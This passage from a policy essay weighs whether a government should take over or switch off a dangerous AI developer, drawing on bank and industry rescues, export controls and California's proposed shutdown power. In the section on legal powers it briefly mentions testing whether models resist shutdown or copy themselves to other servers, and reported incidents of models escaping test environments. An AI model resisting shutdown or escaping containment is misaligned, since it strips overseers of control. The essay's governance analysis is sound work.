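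Schneier and Sanders's case for a rescue is hard to reconcile with their account of the market. One official test of whether a firm is systemic is how easily others could provide the same service. If the leading models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are only months behind, customers could switch, and OpenAI or Anthropic could fail without great disruption. Schneier and Sanders could answer that the research teams are the valuable part of these companies. But other companies or universities might hire those people, and civil service pay would make it hard for a public laboratory to keep them.

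A low price would be another argument for the plan, though Schneier and Sanders do not make it. After a collapse, the state could buy the companies for a fraction of their 2026 value, and existing investors would bear the loss. Northern Rock's shareholders bore a similar loss, but the British government had to act during a bank run. The government would probably have more warning if an AI company were running out of investors.

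### Different reasons for taking control

The actions and proposals of 2026 had four separate aims, and each would lead the state to treat the models differently.

| Aim | Action or proposal | What the state needs | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the profits | Trump's equity stakes | shares | they keep earning money |
| Military use | the Pentagon's threat to compel supply | access on its own terms | they run with fewer limits |
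| Rescue from insolvency | Schneier and Sanders's plan | ownership and public funding | they keep running as a public service |
| Prevent harm | the June export controls | power to restrict users | two went offline for 19 days |

Only the attempt to prevent harm took models away from the public. The other aims depend on keeping the models in use, so a government that took over a developer for one of those reasons might be reluctant to switch off the developer's models later.

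The aims can also conflict within one government. In February the Pentagon objected that Anthropic placed too many limits on the military's use of Claude. In June the Commerce Department acted because the safeguards on Fable 5 seemed too weak, and it wanted more restrictions on everyone else's use of the technology. Both departments said they were protecting national security.

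## Taking over a dangerous AI developer compared with switching it off

A government that considered an AI developer dangerous could take over the company and keep its models running, or it could stop the models and leave the company with its owners. Earlier takeovers give some reason to expect a seizure, but they are an imperfect guide. None of the ten cases was a response to a product that was endangering the public. Japan's takeover of TEPCO came closest, but the Fukushima reactors were already beyond use by then.

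### From dependence to ownership

The argument that a state would keep the models running has four steps. Customers depend on the models, so closing the developer would disrupt their work. Taking it over lets ministers be seen to act without interrupting service. The official they put in charge then has a duty to preserve the business. The state also begins to gain from the company's operation, which gives it less reason to shut the models down.

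The British Steel case supports the claim about dependence, because ministers took control of the company rather than let its furnaces shut down suddenly. An AI developer's customers can probably find a replacement more easily than British Steel's could. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, its users could switch to Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. The greater dependence may be financial, because some of the largest American companies invest in AI developers and sell them computing power.

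Ministers might also prefer a takeover to doing nothing because they want to be seen acting. In the case of British Steel, Parliament passed the emergency law in a day, before anyone had a long-term plan for the works. But an order to stop a model looks just as decisive. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect the same evening and needed no public money. The wish to be seen acting therefore favours a takeover over a shutdown only if ministers expect voters to blame them for the outage a shutdown would cause.

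The duty to preserve the business comes from the law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, under which the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as conservator, could not liquidate the two companies. Congress would have to pass a separate law for an AI developer, and that law could require the conservator to put public safety ahead of preserving the business.

TEPCO is the clearest case of an owner needing its firm to keep operating, because the plan for compensating the victims of one nuclear plant relied on income from another. With an AI developer, the owner's reason would not have to be financial. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. If soldiers and intelligence analysts came to rely on a model, their departments would resist losing it even if the developer ran at a loss. This resistance is the most persuasive part of the argument because it would arise under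 any form of takeover.

### What the state would have to control

Keeping a model running takes much more cooperation than stopping it.

| | To keep the models running | To switch them off |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | a working copy and people who know how to use it | every copy found and locked away |
| Data centers | chips, power and operators every day | computers disconnected once |
| Staff | most engineers stay and work willingly | a few people carry out and check the shutdown |
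| Customers | service and support continue | users find substitutes |
| Copies abroad | out of reach | out of reach |

Anyone with enough computers and a copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model. But in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, former lab engineer jhallard explains that seizing a lab's files would not be enough to stay at the frontier, because much of the most valuable knowledge is in researchers' heads. A rival lab would know immediately how to use seized chips, but it might struggle with methods developed for a different model design.

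The state could repurpose a working data center within weeks, while newly ordered chips take months or years to arrive. Staff are harder to keep than hardware, because researchers in California can move freely between competitors and many of the most important ones are rich enough to resign. The government has some hold over foreign employees through visas and security clearances, but using it could drive away the people the lab most needs.

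Neither a takeover nor a shutdown affects copies of a model that have already left the company. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Thieves may also have copies. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast transcript from December 2026, the host Rob Wiblin calls it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. One advantage of a takeover is that officials inside the company could look for missing copies and check that a shutdown was complete.

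The best reason to keep the Scunthorpe furnaces lit was that a cold furnace might never work again. But a model's weights survive on a disk, and Fable 5 came back the day after the government withdrew its controls. A government that is unsure whether a model is safe can therefore switch it off while it decides. The company may find the wait harder to survive, since it loses revenue and staff while still paying for its computers.

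### How coercion could weaken a lab

The same essay describes a hypothetical case in which the government ruins the company it is trying to control. It begins with a contract dispute like the real one of February 2026. The government forces Anthropic to hand over an existing model on the government's terms, but better models reach the market within three months. Officials then demand the newest model and find it refuses some military requests. The refusals come from its training, so a new contract cannot remove them. After a court fight, Anthropic has to train a version that does not refuse those requests.

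The work takes twice as long, because employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior people resign within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Investors begin to worry that the government will take what they own. The company's valuation falls, which makes it harder to raise the billions it has promised to pay for computing power.

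Anthropic's failure would hurt the large companies that invested in it and supply its computers, so the government now bails it out by guaranteeing its loans and computing contracts. In return, the government takes seats on the board and demands more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, employees' shares lose their value and customers leave. The government ends up controlling a company that no longer makes the best models.

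The bailout is the most familiar part of this story, since Northern Rock's rescue also grew from an emergency loan to guarantees and then to public ownership. There is less evidence for the collapse of morale and investment. Three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, the company released two powerful new models, and its valuation had passed $900 billion. This is only weak evidence against a collapse, though, because losing military contracts is a milder threat than an order to retrain a model.

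A government worried about danger should be more concerned about which staff leave first than about the lab slowing down, which it might welcome. If the alignment researchers leave, the state has the same models but fewer people who know how to control them, and other developers can hire the researchers who left.

Staff may not keep this power to resist a takeover by resigning for long, as jhallard admits, because labs are automating their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would look more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to manage. A government that waited for this change could take over without provoking mass resignations. Automation would remove one of the main practical reasons to prefer a shutdown.

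### Legal powers to stop a model

American law offers no simple way to stop a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview widely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. Just Security argued at the time that no regulator could have required Anthropic to limit the release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers disclose dangerous abilities but do not let regulators halt a release.

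In June the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI complied with a similar request and at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, while warning that such oversight should not become the long-term default. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though Congress had never set up an approval process.

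Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how courts would treat such a process. Under the licensing system they study, a company would have to show that a model was safe before training it, publishing its weights or selling access to it. They compare this with the way American agencies certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear plants. They conclude that the system would require a new law, because courts expect Congress itself to authorize such important powers. They also worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

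Developers might claim that a licensing system violates their freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it did protect models, they expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper procedures. The question remains open because their main precedent, a 1990s case about encryption software, is not binding.

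A ban on publishing dangerous research, such as how to build another model like the one being stopped, would be much harder to defend than an order to stop the model itself. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for a direct shutdown power that the state could use when a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials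 would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

Developers would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare for a shutdown. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes plans for stopping training, disabling AI agents and cutting off access. Independent testers would regularly check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. But according to the recommendations, models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

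This is a better design than the June order, which gave no reasons, set no end date and depended on users' nationality. But California's legislature has not adopted it, and a court might struggle to decide quickly whether a danger is "imminent". In June, for example, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's discovery was.

Just Security prefers a power to pause models before their release, without interfering in training or testing. This would avoid the complaint that shutdown rules discourage open-source developers, but it would miss dangers that arise during training or testing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

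China already requires security assessments before many public AI services launch. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

### Whether public ownership makes a model safer

A state guarantee can end a bank run without changing the bank's loans, but a change of ownership doesn't alter a dangerous model's abilities or flaws. A new owner could add safeguards, turn away some customers or stop training, but a regulator with the right powers could order all of that without buying the company.

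The safety argument for public ownership is that private owners cannot be trusted with such a dangerous technology. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He also criticizes Anthropic's position, which he reads as wanting regulators to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This criticism is a little unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms acceptable. But private companies earn money by releasing models, and public ownership could free them from investors' demands.

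But governments have their own reasons to keep a dangerous technology. States with nuclear weapons have mostly kept them, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic did.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full public ownership and partial stakes. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas a government that owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and techniques to support. He prefers to address the risks with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This is a good argument against owning the industry for decades, but it is weaker against a short takeover of one company, where the government would mainly be deciding whether a dangerous model should run. General rules like those he prefers could also let a regulator stop any unsafe model.

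RBS pulled out of global investment banking while it was state-owned, which makes it the best precedent for a takeover that improves safety. A state-owned AI developer could withdraw its dangerous model and stop training new ones while still serving customers with older models. Public money could pay staff and suppliers, so the company would not need income from the dangerous model. A shutdown order alone would not provide that money. But RBS took years to shrink, and state ownership was not the only cause.

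The June suspension needed no change of ownership, but it lasted only 19 days, which is too short to test whether a developer could survive a long shutdown or whether customers would tolerate one. Critics cited by NDTV Profit complained that the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, and a longer shutdown would make that complaint harder to dismiss.

### An illustration of harm and duration

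Suppose a model causes expected harm h each month it runs, where expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A takeover removes a fraction r of this harm through better safeguards, leaving (1 − r)h each month. Switching the model off removes all of this harm but leaves users without a service, and their loss shrinks as they find substitutes.

Suppose h is 10 and r is 70%, so a takeover leaves harm of 3 a month. Suppose also that the outage causes harm of 10 in its first month and 20% less each month than the month before. After T months, total harm is 3T under the takeover and 50 × (1 − 0.8ᵀ) from the outage, which never exceeds 50.

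| Length | Harm that remains under a takeover | Cost of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | 37 |
| 1 year | 36 | 47 |
| 2 years | 72 | 50 |
| 10 years | 360 | 50 |

The takeover does about half as much damage as the outage over six months and seven times as much over ten years. It becomes the worse choice during the seventeenth month. The takeover needs to remove about 39% of the harm to be the better choice over six months, and about 96% over ten years.

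On these numbers, a minister who expected to keep control for six months would be right to choose the takeover. But states gave up control within five years in only four of the ten historical cases, and if control lasted longer than the minister expected, the takeover would have been the wrong choice.

A small monthly risk can add up over a long takeover. If a takeover leaves a 0.03% chance of catastrophe each month, the chance is about 0.2% over six months but about 3.5% over ten years.

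The government could also use a takeover to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose it runs the model for six months while users move to substitutes, then switches it off. The takeover allows harm of 18, and the later outage adds only about 13 because most users have already moved. The total of 31 is well below the 50 from an immediate and permanent shutdown. But users will move only if they believe the shutdown is coming. If they wait, the total is 68.

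These results depend on users finding substitutes. If the harm from the outage stayed at 10 a month, the takeover would be better however long it lasted. If the outage's harm settled at a lower level, a long takeover would eventually be worse only if its own monthly harm was above that level.

A model may become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, but a state-owned developer might become more dangerous if it kept training new models. Stolen copies would do the same harm whether the state took over the developer or switched it off, so they would not affect the comparison.

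### Designing a takeover that ends

A law could set an end date for the takeover, but it would have to specify what happens if nobody acts. Returning a dangerous AI developer to its shareholders with its models running would end state control but leave the danger in place. A safer rule would stop the models on the end date unless the legislature openly voted to extend the takeover. It would also end any government contracts made under the law, unlike the US Treasury's contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which stayed in force after the emergency power behind them expired.

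A duty to shut down unless safety is shown would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep a model running. The 2008 American law similarly required receivership for an insolvent mortgage company, but the Treasury's payments kept that requirement from taking effect. Officials could similarly evade an AI rule if they controlled the tests. Proof of safety is also hard to define, because a model that passes every test may still have a weakness that nobody has found. The rule would change little if the standard of proof were loose, and it might shut down every advanced model if the standard were very strict.

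OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead puts the burden on the government. It proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release. If the center missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. This rule may be reasonable for an ordinary product launch, but if it applied to a company that the state had seized as dangerous, a shortage of testers would become a reason to keep the models running.

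TEPCO's long wait to restart its reactors is good evidence that the regulator should be separate from the owner. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, one official holds both roles.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the testing center could recommend changes but not block a release, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior official. Such a center could do little to restrain a government that owned the developer. To restrain it, the center would need the power to stop models, a secure budget and protection from political dismissal. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Collins* makes it hard to give that protection to an agency with a single director.

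Outside auditors could help, though they also have conflicts of interest. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing nonprofit METR, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The state's experts suggest officials could assign evaluations so that companies no longer hire their own examiners. A California regulator would be more independent of a federal owner than any federal agency, but the federal government would probably dispute its authority.

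Keeping the developer's revenue out of the treasury would remove the incentive that the profit sweep created. The money could cover running costs and help customers move to other suppliers. It should not pay for past damage, because victims would then depend on the models staying in use, as TEPCO's victims depend on its reactors. Even without the income, the government might still not exit quickly. British Steel cost £1.3 million a day, and ministers still took 15 months to settle who would own it.

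A ban on revenue would also leave the military benefits in place. The law could remove those only by barring the armed forces and intelligence agencies from using the seized models, which they would surely oppose.

Legislators would have more time to argue for such limits before an emergency than during one. 80,000 Hours sees signs that large majorities in the Congress elected in November 2026 might support "kill switches". But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.
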